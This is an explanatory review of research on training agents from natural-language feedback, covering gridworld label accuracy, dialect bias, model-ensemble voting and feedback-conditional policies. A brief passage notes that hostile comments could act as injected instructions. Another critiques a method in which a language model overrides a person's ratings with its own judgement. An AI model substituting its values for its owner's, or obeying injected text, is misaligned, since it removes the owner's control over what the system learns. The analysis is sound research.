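Comments averaged about 17 words with or without instructions, but the language model's labels were more accurate when people had been instructed. In the instructed group, 70.6% of the labels correctly marked a square as on or off the route. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues report that instructions raised accuracy by 19.1%. If they mean percentage points, accuracy was about 51.5% without instructions. Labels based on choices between routes were 63.7% accurate. When the sentiment method labelled a square as good, the square was on the route only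 35.4% of the time.

The instructed group was also the only one that gave more positive than negative feedback. This is useful because positive feedback identifies a square on the route, while negative feedback only rules out one of the many squares off it.

Teachers also agreed more with each other when given instructions. Labels from two people's comments on the same attempt overlapped by an average of 10% without instructions and 22% with them. Even instructed teachers therefore gave the agent quite different information about the same mistakes.

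Language is appealing as feedback because people already know how to use it, but to get these gains, the teachers had to learn which remarks the system could represent. The owner of a cleaning robot might accept two paragraphs of instructions, but visitors or children would be less likely to follow them.

### Results with other language models

The researchers also gave the comments they had collected to six other language models and trained new agents on the resulting labels:

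| Model | Exact success, instructed teachers | Exact success, uninstructed teachers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.8% | 2.2% |
| Sonar | 15.7% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o | 25.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 25.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 25.2% | 8.8% |
| o1 | 27.5% | 4.4% |
| Sonar-reasoning | 31.4% | 4.4% |

GPT-4o's 0% with uninstructed teachers in the main experiment is not a limit on what a language model can learn from such comments. GPT-4.5 reached 8.8%, though that was only 4 of 45 experiments. The differences among the better models are also small in absolute terms. With instructed teachers, Sonar-reasoning succeeded in three more experiments than GPT-4o.

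Average errors show the effect of the model more clearly. With instructed teachers, the agent made 4.7 wrong steps out of ten when GPT-3.5 read the comments and 2.3 when Sonar-reasoning did. With uninstructed teachers, the figures were 6.7 and 4.5. The agent did almost as well with the weakest model and instructed teachers as it did with the strongest model and uninstructed teachers.

After the first round, teachers commented on routes that an agent had chosen after learning from GPT-4o's labels. The other models might have done slightly better if teachers had responded to the mistakes of agents trained on those models' labels. All seven models are well behind those available in late 2026, and a newer one may depend less on instructions. Even a newer model could not learn much from the comment about the grey path and the star, because the prompt contains neither.

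### A robot arm and a Rubik's cube

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues tested their method on two more tasks, with one of the authors giving the feedback. In the first, the simulated robot arm had to reach a target placed in three positions. Ten comments increased the agent's reward by 40%, and the reward model gave high values only to a small area around the target. When the feedback was ten comparisons instead, the reward model still gave high values to large parts of the space, and the agent at first kept repeating a movement with the arm fully bent. An agent that received the true reward did better than both of these agents.

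In the second task, the front of a Rubik's cube had to show an orange X, which requires five orange squares. The agent produced the X after ten comments, while ten comparisons led to no meaningful improvement. An agent trained on the true reward, which gave points for each correct square, got stuck at three of the five squares. Changing how fast it learned did not help.

The result for the true reward is less surprising given the comments the author wrote. The first comment included "The goal is to have an orange X", and later ones described which squares to add. The agent with the true reward received only a score for patterns it had already produced, so it had to discover the X by trial and error. The experiment shows how useful a description of the goal can be when the teacher knows exactly what the goal is.

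On a second pattern, the Italian flag, five comments led to almost twice the reward that five comparisons did, but learning stopped at 6.67 out of a possible 7.88 points. The researchers suggest that the result already looked good enough to the person giving feedback, which may be a disadvantage of human feedback.

An author who knows how a system interprets comments can teach it unusually well. Neither task included ordinary users or a sentiment baseline, so only the grid experiments compare language models with sentiment parsers.

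### Where the gain came from

The sentiment baseline in the grid experiments was much simpler than the parser it was meant to represent. Researchers asked participants in the baseline group for "a sentiment rating (how good or how bad)" and suggested answers such as "it is horrible" or "amazing". A program then applied the score to every square on the route. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Text Feedback (RLHTF)*, a poster by Martin-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi about the same project, describes the baseline in the same way and attributes it to Sumers and colleagues.

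The parser that Sumers and colleagues built spreads only general praise and criticism in this way. It links instructions and descriptions to specific targets, but the people in the sentiment group had no reason to write either. The experiment therefore compares detailed comments with one-word verdicts as much as it compares a language model with a parser.

Both simulated teachers were always right, but one gave a total for the whole attempt and the other labeled each square. The labels cut the error by more than half and raised exact success from 0% to 25%, so finer credit assignment alone can produce a gap as large as the one between the sentiment group and the instructed group. Even an accurate total never led to an exact route within four rounds, so a program that read every verdict perfectly would probably have scored close to 0% too.

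Richer feedback made the most difference at the start. After a single comment, the instructed group's error had fallen by 42%, below the level reached with correct labels for every visited square. The teachers had an advantage because they could point to squares the agent had not yet visited. Credit assignment cannot explain the difference, because the simulated teacher's labels were perfect. By the fourth round, error was just as low with the correct labels.

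Instructions account for the whole increase in exact success with GPT-4o, from 0% to 25.5%, but they could help only because the system turned comments into labels for individual squares. The three causes depend on each other, and the researchers did not vary them separately, so the results don't show what percentage of the total gain came from each.

Replacing GPT-3.5 with Sonar-reasoning roughly halved the instructed group's error, even though the comments, the prompt and the method for updating rewards stayed the same. This is the best evidence that interpretation itself matters. But the test compared a weak language model with a strong one, so it doesn't show how a parser with hand-written rules would perform against either.

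A parser built from a few search patterns might do fairly well with instructed teachers, because the instructions steered them towards phrases like "step number 6 is good" and "to the left of the couch". It would probably struggle more with uninstructed comments, where the language model's flexibility should be most useful. In this study, though, GPT-4o learned no exact routes from uninstructed comments.

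A fairer comparison would use the same sentences for both methods. The messages that Sumers and colleagues recorded would suit this because each teacher's true reward function is known and the parser's scores on them already exist. A language model could supply the sentiment score and the target of each remark, while the regression that updates the weights stayed the same. Any change in the agent's score would then come from how the words were interpreted.

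## How do a language model's own errors and values enter the reward?

When a sentiment parser makes a mistake, such as scoring "pink circles" 0, anyone can trace it to a word list or a rule. A language model's mistakes are harder to find because the model can return a well-formed answer, such as "b3 is good", for a remark that had nothing to do with b3.

A wrong label looks just like a right one. In the gridworld study by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, the reward model gave every label the same weight, whether the language model took the square from the comment or guessed it.

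### Guesswork where context is missing

People often refer to things that the prompt leaves out. One gridworld teacher complained that the latest attempt was worse than the first and told the agent to go back to the first, but the prompt described only the latest. The researchers warn that a model may then invent or misread the teacher's intent. Instructing teachers made this less common but did not eliminate it.

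A reward can also depend on a language model's guess about what the data mean. In *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Nazir and Banerjee (2025) had a language model rate the actions of a simulated car. Their published prompt gives each action as a number without explaining the numbers. In their sample answer, the model took action 0 to mean doing nothing and marked it down for failing to avoid a collision. If 0 stood for a lane change, the model marked the car down for doing nothing when it had changed lanes.

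*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns from drivers who speak while turning the wheel. The system performed worse when the researchers hid the steering correction from the language model, because a remark like "Be careful" does not identify the danger. With the right context, the model can usefully fill gaps in what people say. When one participant said "coin" instead of "cone", the model recovered the intended word because there was a cone on the road and no coin.

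### The model's own idea of what is good

The vaguer a remark is, the more the model relies on what it learned about people in general to interpret it. If the owner of a cleaning robot says "Do better tomorrow", a model might label the slow parts of the trip as bad because most people want a fast robot, even though this owner was annoyed about the kitchen.

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) shows that language models can agree with each other more than they agree with people. Three models classified what had gone wrong for the student in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring sessions. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the consensus of human experts who had discussed their disagreements. The task resembles reading feedback, since both require inferring something the speaker did not state.

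In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that the models expected people to choose more rationally than they did. A reward learner with this assumption could treat an owner's careless remark as evidence of a real preference. Human listeners might do the same, because the models' inferences about other people's choices resembled people's own.

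### Dialects and cultures

Misreadings affect some speakers more than others. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, the kind developers use to train chatbots, on texts in White Mainstream English and versions in African American Language. The models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on the African American Language texts and often gave them lower scores.

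These reward models rate answers rather than interpret feedback, so the gap may be a different size when a model interprets a robot owner's remarks. Even a small gap matters if it always affects the same person. Suppose a model correctly labels 90 of one person's 100 remarks and 86 of another's. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 80 for the first person and 72 for the second, so the second has to make about 11% more remarks to have the same influence on the reward.

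One likely cause is the training text, in which written forms of many English dialects are probably underrepresented, according to *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025). Another is missing cultural knowledge. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites research in which models relied on surface cues and missed the context needed to recognise sarcasm and hate speech. Word lists have gaps too, but a speaker can find a missing regional word for "good" and add it.

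### Prompts, updates and hostile text

The designers' wording of the prompt can change the labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compared versions of a prompt intended to mean the same thing. Restructuring the clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to the other versions. Turning verbs into nouns moved them by 16.5 points relative to the original, while replacing words with synonyms made no significant difference. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found similar instability, especially in tasks that require interpretation.

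Rewording had little effect on Tarakli and colleagues' cube-fetching robot, perhaps because its model chose from a short list of moves, which leaves less room for interpretation.

The model can also change. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that providers may update cloud-based models without notice, and advises users to record the model version and the prompt. In the gridworld study, how much agents learned from the same comments depended on the model, so an update could change what a robot learns from the same remark. If the robot also stores the original remarks, its designers can run the new version on them and compare the results.

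Martín-Urcelay and colleagues warn that malicious people could use a feedback channel to teach an agent harmful behaviour. False praise can mislead any reward learner, including one that learns from button presses. Language models add a risk that word lists don't have, because they receive both the feedback and the designers' instructions as text. Someone can therefore write a comment that the model treats as an instruction. Restricting the model's output to fixed labels limits the damage, but the labels can still be wrong.

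### A model that corrects human feedback

Nazir and Banerjee propose using a language model to detect and correct flaws in people's feedback. Their agent drove a car on a simulated four-lane highway with 50 vehicles. The simulator rewarded speed and keeping to the right-hand lane, and penalised collisions. At each step, the agent's total reward was the simulator's reward plus a feedback score.

The scores in this experiment came from three sets of rules, not from human feedback. The researchers call the sets "ideal", "aggressive" and "conservative". "Bias" here means a departure from the ideal rules.

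In the correction method, the language model, a small version of Mistral, received the driving data and the score from the aggressive rules. It either accepted the score or called it biased and supplied its own. In a published example, it replaced a score of 0 with 0.3, "encouraging improvement". The researchers also tested the model as the only source of feedback. The main results were:

| Source of feedback | Average steps driven (maximum 40) | Average total reward |
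|---|---|---|
| Ideal rules | 40.0 | 28.472 |
| Aggressive rules | 10.2 | 9.006 |
| Conservative rules | 8.2 | 7.039 |
| Language model alone | 40.0 | 28.472 |
| Aggressive rules with corrections | 40.0 | 28.472 |

Biased scores clearly harmed the agent, but the biases were extreme. Even the conservative rules penalised braking before a possible collision and rewarded accelerating. They also scored two or three lane changes above staying in lane. The aggressive rules gave the same scores in these cases and differed only in their scores for a clear road and for speed in the densest traffic. The drop to 7.039 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of feedback from cautious people.

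The three best results are identical to three decimal places. In two harder traffic scenes, the language model alone again matched the ideal rules exactly, at 14.174 and 13.299. The agents probably drove the same way, in which case the experiment could not detect differences between the kinds of feedback used to train them.

The researchers also trained a separate reward model on the biased scores, without using a language model. This reward model smoothed out much of the error and raised the reward to 24.269. Most of the improvement over the aggressive rules therefore did not require a language model to judge the feedback.

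### When correction becomes substitution

The correction method combines the person's score, h, and the language model's score, m, as follows:

final score = h if the model accepts h, and m if it does not

If the model rejects every score that differs from its own score m by more than a tolerance t, the final score is always within t of m, however strongly the person disagrees. If t is 0, the person has no influence, although the system still collects feedback.

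Nazir and Banerjee's results cannot show whether the model corrected a person's feedback or replaced it with its own judgement, because the corrected feedback and the model's own feedback produced the same reward. A better test would use two people with different but reasonable preferences, such as a driver who likes to overtake and one who would rather stay behind a lorry. The system should learn a different reward for each person if it corrects mistakes, but would learn the same reward for both if it substitutes its own judgement.

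The same problem arises with the household robot. Suppose it charges fully in the kitchen without bumping into anything, and the owner responds with −1. A model given only the battery level and collision record could label this rating biased and replace it with a positive one. But the owner gave feedback because the robot's data did not contain the owner's preference.

Correcting feedback is easier to justify when the evidence comes from the speaker. Changing "coin" to "cone" brought the text closer to what the driver meant. Another driver in that study said "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it, which was a good reason to doubt either the words or the steering. Earlier remarks by the same person could also provide such evidence.

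Designers may have good safety reasons to stop an owner from rewarding collisions, but they can do this with a rule that the owner can read. If the system instead treats the limit as a correction of bias, it records a preference that the owner does not have.

A language model may also overlook biases that it shares with people, since it is unlikely to flag an error in a person's ratings that it would have made itself. In its review of earlier research, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that people rate assertive answers as more factual than they are and prefer answers that agree with their own views. Automatic judges favour longer answers, and people and models share several such biases.

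### Agreement between models

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues suggest having several models interpret each comment and keeping only the labels that most of them produce. When five models labeled squares from the gridworld comments, the labels that all five agreed on were correct 84% of the time, compared with 43% for labels that only one model produced.

Instructing the teachers also made the models agree more often:

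| Labels produced by | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 10.3% | 20.4% |
| At least three models | 48.5% | 73.3% |
| Only one model | 30.1% | 13.5% |

Keeping only majority labels would therefore discard about a quarter of instructed teachers' labels and just over half of uninstructed teachers' labels. The researchers did not train agents on the filtered labels, so it is unclear whether the gain in accuracy would outweigh the loss of information. Some of the discarded labels may have been useful. Only about a fifth of the squares were on the route, so a "good" label that was right 43% of the time would still be much better than a random guess.

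A vote works best when the voters make different mistakes, and language models often make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. To estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used this formula:

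effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 give 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would equal only about 2.6 votes. Unanimous verdicts were correct 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. On one of the three datasets, the whole panel scored 77.7%, while its best member scored 84.2%.

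*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered multiple-choice legal questions incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer.

Shared training may explain much of why language models make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests that this is because the models learned from much of the same internet text, their developers used similar human feedback to make them helpful, and their architectures are alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more on wrong answers when they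 came from the same developer, and also when they were more accurate. Replacing the weak models in a panel with better ones may therefore make its errors more alike.

Models can also make the same error because of the question itself. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) lists properties of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as other possible causes of shared errors, though removing suspect answers changed its results only slightly. A reward learner would have this problem if its prompt included a comment about a path but not the path itself, since no choice of models could supply the missing path.

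A second model can still help detect the first model's errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) paired small models with more accurate ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. It measured how often each warning signal ranked a right answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement with the second model scored 0.61 to 0.84, and in all 13 pairings it scored higher than the consistency of the first model's answers to the same question asked ten times. If the more accurate model is affordable, though, a designer could use that model to interpret the feedback instead.

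### Questions and stated uncertainty

A system can ask the speaker instead of guessing. In Bila and colleagues' block-building game, a correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong guess loses 10, and asking a question loses 5. A guess that is right with probability p therefore earns 20p − 10 points on average, while asking first earns 5 if the answer makes the correct choice clear, so asking is better whenever p is below 75%. With the same stakes in the gridworld, a label given by all five models would be reliable enough to accept, but the system should ask about a label given by only one.

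The difficulty is estimating p, and the models in that game did not act on their own uncertainty. A designer can make it easier for a model to avoid guessing. *Nek Minit* (2025), a study of sarcasm in Australian and Indian English, let the model answer "needs_context" when it was uncertain.

Varying the prompt is another way to find doubtful remarks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had models classify texts with 64 prompts. For a label with two possible values, it measured disagreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of prompts that produced one of the values. This is 0 when all the prompts agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. Disagreement between prompts was generally higher for texts on which people also disagreed. If a model labelled a remark as praise with 48 of the 64 prompts, the measure would be 0.375, and the robot could ask the owner what the remark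 meant.

Asking one model the same question many times is a weak check on its errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and maths questions and found that a model's agreement with itself predicted correctness only weakly, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. Self-agreement was least useful for the most consistent frontier model, which was overconfident without being more accurate.

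QuickLAP uses the model's stated confidence to decide how much its interpretation should count. One language model selects the features that a remark is about. Another proposes a change μ to each feature's weight and gives its confidence, which a formula converts into a variance σ². High confidence gives a low variance. The system then combines μ with ΔΦ, the change in the feature caused by the driver's steering:

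change in weight = (σ² × ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

Λ is larger for features that the remark does not seem to be about, which keeps their weights nearly fixed. Suppose Λ is 1, the steering suggests a change of 1 and the remark suggests a change of 4. If the model is confident and σ² is 0.1, the weight changes by 4.1 / 1.1, or about 3.7. If the model is unsure and σ² is 9, the weight changes by 13 / 10, or 1.3, which is much closer to the steering's 1.

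Abi Nader and colleagues tested this with 15 non-experts. The full system learned the intended driving style more accurately than one that used only steering (p = 0.040) or one that updated the reward from language alone (p = 0.015). Participants often gave indirect instructions, such as "move to the right lane", that did not match any of the system's features, so the steering supplied useful information. However, the formula depends on the model being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. The researchers assumed this and describe calibrating the model's confidence as an open problem.

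### Showing the speaker what the system inferred

The owner can also check the inferred reward directly. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas tested this in *From Weights to Words* (2026) with preferences inferred from choices. In one study, 450 people decided which of two actions was more ethical in everyday dilemmas. In another, 449 people chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what it implied, such as a liking for emotional depth. One group could approve or remove each statement, and another could change its strength on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love".

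For moral dilemmas, approving or removing statements improved predictions of people's other choices by 4.5 percentage points. For films, accuracy fell by 0.7 points, which was not significant. Adjusting the strength improved accuracy by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. The feedback helped most when people had made only a few choices, as is the case when a robot has just arrived in a home.

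In both studies, people preferred the summaries that used their feedback, including the film summaries that had not improved predictions. An owner's approval is therefore weak evidence that the inferred reward is accurate. People may approve a description because it sounds right or flattering.

The available statements also limit what people can correct. A language model chose the ten dimensions for each topic, and Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that these may reflect the model's biases. If the robot displays "You dislike the robot being in the kitchen", the owner can remove or weaken the statement. But the owner can't explain that the problem arises only during cooking without a statement that mentions cooking or a box to type one in.

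### A sentiment parser as a second reading

Kohli recommends combining models that process information in different ways. A sentiment parser is one candidate, since it takes little compute and its errors come from a word list. By Kohli's formula, two language models whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 count as 2 / 1.39, or about 1.4, independent votes. Replacing one of them with a parser whose errors were unrelated would raise this to 2, but only if the parser were as accurate as the language model.

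VADER is usually less accurate than a language model, so it makes more sense to use it to flag possible errors than to give its labels equal weight. If the owner says "That was terrible" and the language model returns a "good" label, the disagreement is a reason to ask the owner. But VADER cannot check what a remark refers to, so it would miss a label attached to the wrong square. It would also raise false alarms, for example when a language model correctly reads "Great, the kitchen again" as a complaint.

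The two methods may also share more errors than their designs suggest. Kohli cites earlier research in which combining language models for sentiment analysis improved results only marginally, apparently because their errors were not independent. Adding a word list might not help with irony, since the mistakes of the language models that Cao and colleagues tested usually came from taking ironic remarks literally. A weak language model and VADER could both score the kitchen remark as praise, in which case comparing them would not reveal the error.

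## Does the feedback need to become a number at all?

State labels, action ratings and reward code all produce numbers that an agent maximises. An agent that is itself a language model can also learn directly from the words of the feedback. Since 2025, several research groups have argued that converting feedback into a score discards most of its information.

### What a score leaves out

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, give the example of two chatbot answers, one correct but redundant and the other compact but full of typos. A reviewer might give both a score of 0.8, but the chatbot can't learn from that score that it should shorten the first and proofread the second. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *More Than a Score*, describe a similar problem in book recommendations. A fantasy reader might give the same low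 rating to a list of finance books and a list of fantasy novels they have already read, although the two lists need opposite corrections.

The score for a mixed or uncertain remark is also arbitrary. "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" could reasonably be scored 0.3, 0.5 or not at all. Luo and colleagues add that scores from different tasks are hard to compare. Praise is easier to get on a simple sum than on a difficult program, which distorts training when a model learns both at once.

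These objections apply most strongly to a single score for a whole attempt. A negative weight on a feature for being in the kitchen is also a number, but it keeps most of what the owner meant by "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen".

### Can a reward express every goal?

In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. The hypothesis is about goals rather than remarks, so if it is true, some reward function captures what the robot's owner wants, even if a program scores every one of the owner's remarks badly.

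In one sense the hypothesis is easy to satisfy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if the goal is for the agent to follow a particular policy, the reward can be +1 whenever the agent takes the policy's action and −1 otherwise. But to write that reward, a designer would already have to know the right action in every state.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when it holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them. A reward that depends only on the agent's latest observation and action can express those preferences if and only if they satisfy five conditions:

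- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor, γ.

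The value of a history, u, then follows the formula:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here t is one step, h is everything after it, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much the later steps count. Bowling and colleagues extend the result from the agent's preferences to a designer's, which is closer to the case of a robot and its owner.

People's goals can break these conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward function cannot represent a person's inability to compare some options, as might happen when an owner weighs privacy against safety. Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, prove that such a reward cannot express some multi-objective or risk-averse tasks. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that minimum requirements are also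 a problem, because an animal needs to keep its body within survivable limits rather than maximise anything.

A simple household preference can be impossible to express as a reward function. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates a theorem that in any finite environment of the usual kind, policies can be divided into acceptable and unacceptable ones in a way that no reward function can reproduce. Suppose an owner wants the robot to keep to the same side of the hallway on the way out and on the way back, but does not mind which. Let the rewards for left and right be a and b on the way out, and c and d on the way back. The acceptable trips earn a + c and b + d, and the unacceptable ones earn a + d and b + c. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable trips cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

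The designer can solve this problem by adding to the state which side the agent used on the way out, then rewarding the agent for using the same side on the way back. Many apparent failures of scalar reward have a similar solution, but somebody has to notice what is missing from the state.

Abel and Ho also explain that a reward of "7" has meaning only through the preferences that the whole reward function expresses. The reward hypothesis can therefore be true while the objection to scoring remarks also stands. A suitable reward function may exist, but the word "great" doesn't determine which number to give it.

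### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

Luo and colleagues' alternative is the feedback-conditional policy, which uses the feedback as part of the model's input. Training has four steps:

1. A language model answers a question.
2. A reviewer comments on the answer in words.
3. A program puts the comment in front of the question, and the model trains to produce the answer that received it.
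4. When training is over, the user puts praise such as "Correct and clear" in front of a new question.

The training data include bad answers along with the criticism they received, so the model learns which kinds of answer attract which comments. If x is the question, o the answer and c the comment, the objective is to maximise the average of:

log π(o | x, c)

This is the ordinary way of training a language model to reproduce a text, and it needs no reward. With enough data, asking for praise c⁺ gives each answer a probability of:

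π(o | x, c⁺) ∝ π_ref(o | x) × p(c⁺ | x, o)

π_ref is the original model, and p(c⁺ | x, o) is the probability that the reviewer would respond to answer o with that praise. Suppose the original model gives a careless answer 90% of the time and a careful one 10% of the time, and the reviewer praises 10% of careless answers and 90% of careful ones. The products are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the careful answer now appears half the time.

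A number is still implicit in this formula. Luo and colleagues prove that the resulting policy also maximises a reward of log p(c⁺ | x, o), minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The model therefore behaves as if it were maximising the chance of praise, although no program calculates that chance. If a reviewer praises answers for bad reasons, the model learns to give those answers.

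An online stage then improves the model. The model answers new questions, each preceded by a request for an answer that would earn praise such as "Correct and clear". The reviewer comments on each answer, and the model trains on the answer together with that comment. If the reviewer found the answer confused, the model learns to associate it with criticism, even though the request was for praise. The improved model then produces the next batch of answers.

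Luo and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, and compared it with two methods that use scores. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains the model only on its correct answers. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of maths problems and three of general reasoning questions:

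| Training | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Correct answers only, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The full method did about as well as the best method using scores, and the 0.3-point difference is too small to matter. This is a respectable result because methods using scores have an advantage in maths. Answers there are right or wrong, so a single number loses less information than it would in a matter of taste.

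The model learned what the comments meant. On one set of maths problems, it was right 68.5% of the time when asked for an answer that would earn praise and 17.1% when asked for one that would earn harsh criticism. The untrained model scored 63.8%. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of the answers contained code.

However, GPT-5-nano, a small model from OpenAI, wrote all the feedback rather than people, and its prompt included the correct final answer. It also scored each answer, and the researchers used those scores to choose which comments counted as praise. The method trained without a reward, but preparing its data still required scores and an answer key.

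The researchers also had GPT-5-nano imitate ordinary users, with remarks such as "I am confused. There seems to be a mistake in your solution." The model trained on these vaguer comments scored 32.8% on maths, compared with 35.3% for reviewer-style comments under the same settings. This was still well above the untrained model's 27.0%. Real users, however, would be less consistent and would not have the answer key.

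Praise for brevity made training unstable. When the requested comments included words like "concise", the model gave shorter answers, received more praise for being concise, and then shortened its answers further. The researchers fixed this by removing comments about length. Learning from words therefore did not stop the model from optimizing for one part of the feedback at the expense of the rest.

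### Using a critique once or learning from it

A language model can also use criticism immediately, without further training. If a user writes "Step 3 has an error", the model reads the remark and revises its answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), distinguishes this use of feedback at run time from training that changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Run-time feedback normally affects only the current attempt. A system can store it in memory for later use, but a mistaken remark can then cause errors for longer.

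In one example from *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot that had to water a plant with a spray bottle. After it failed, the researchers ran two new attempts from the same starting point. Both prompts described three of the failed actions, but only one included a critic's explanation that the nozzle had faced away from the plant. The robot with the critique watered the plant, while the other squeezed the trigger with the bottle pointing the wrong way. This is only one case, and because the model's weights didn't change, it might repeat the mistake without the critique.

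Training can make the improvement last. In Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, a model answers a question, reads a critique and writes a revision. It then trains to produce the revision from the original question alone, so that it no longer needs the critique. The size and direction of each update depend on:

A = R(revision) − average R(first answers)

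R is a score, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model answers the same question eight times and gets it right twice, and all eight revisions are correct. Then A = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for each revision, and the revisions become more likely. If the formula subtracted the average score of the revisions instead, A would be 1 − 1 = 0 and the model would learn nothing from them.

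Song and colleagues also tried having the model predict the critique of its answer as an extra training task. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and took the critiques from Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model. The table shows how well the model's first answers did after training, without any critique:

| Task | GRPO, scores only | Training on revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles about truth-tellers and liars | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
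| Finding the shortest path | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, school competition maths | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing, scored from 1 to 10 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The untrained model solved only 5.8% of the truth-teller puzzles and 3.4% of the path problems. A model that almost always fails can learn very little from a score, because it must succeed by chance before there is anything to reinforce. A critique can explain what went wrong in a failed attempt.

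To check that the content of the critiques mattered, the researchers replaced them with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct, and training on revisions worked less well. But the critic was about thirty times the size of the learner, so some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge of the problems. The owner of a household robot would know more than the robot about their own preferences, but much less about how to express them as useful corrections.

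*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats the critique and the score as equally important. Its system, DITTO, trains a language model to imitate how people think and talk. DITTO puts first drafts and revisions into one group and compares each score with the group's average. It also trains the model separately to make better use of critiques. Across ten tasks, DITTO averaged 0.726, compared with 0.678 for GRPO. The largest gain was in choosing the reply that best matched a particular person's style, where accuracy rose from 47% to 61%. DITTO did slightly worse on two tasks. Each task had about 100 test questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

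One test compared GRPO and DITTO in a social game where characters pursue private goals and try to keep secrets. GRPO combined several ratings, including one for keeping secrets, into a single reward, and the model became worse at keeping secrets during training. DITTO preserved this ability better because its critiques could mention a leaked secret even when the leak hardly changed the total rating. A value that matters a great deal to someone could be lost in the same way if it rarely affects the overall score.

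Critiques help only if they express the right person's preferences. Chen and colleagues trained a shopping recommender with reviews from a language model that simulated a real customer, based on that customer's earlier reviews. In one example, the simulated customer rejected *Twilight* and asked for "less romance and more adventure", and the recommender switched to *The Lightning Thief*. For phone accessories, the real customer's actual next item was among the top ten suggestions 5.3% of the time, compared with 4.8% for a similar method that used only scores.

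When the researchers replaced the reviews with "I like it" or "I do not like it", the results were about the same as with no written feedback. Giving the recommender another customer's review of the same item produced worse results than giving it none. More detailed feedback can therefore worsen results more when it is wrong. The simulated customers were also imperfect, since their ratings differed from the real ones by an average of 0.6 to 0.8 stars on a five-point scale.

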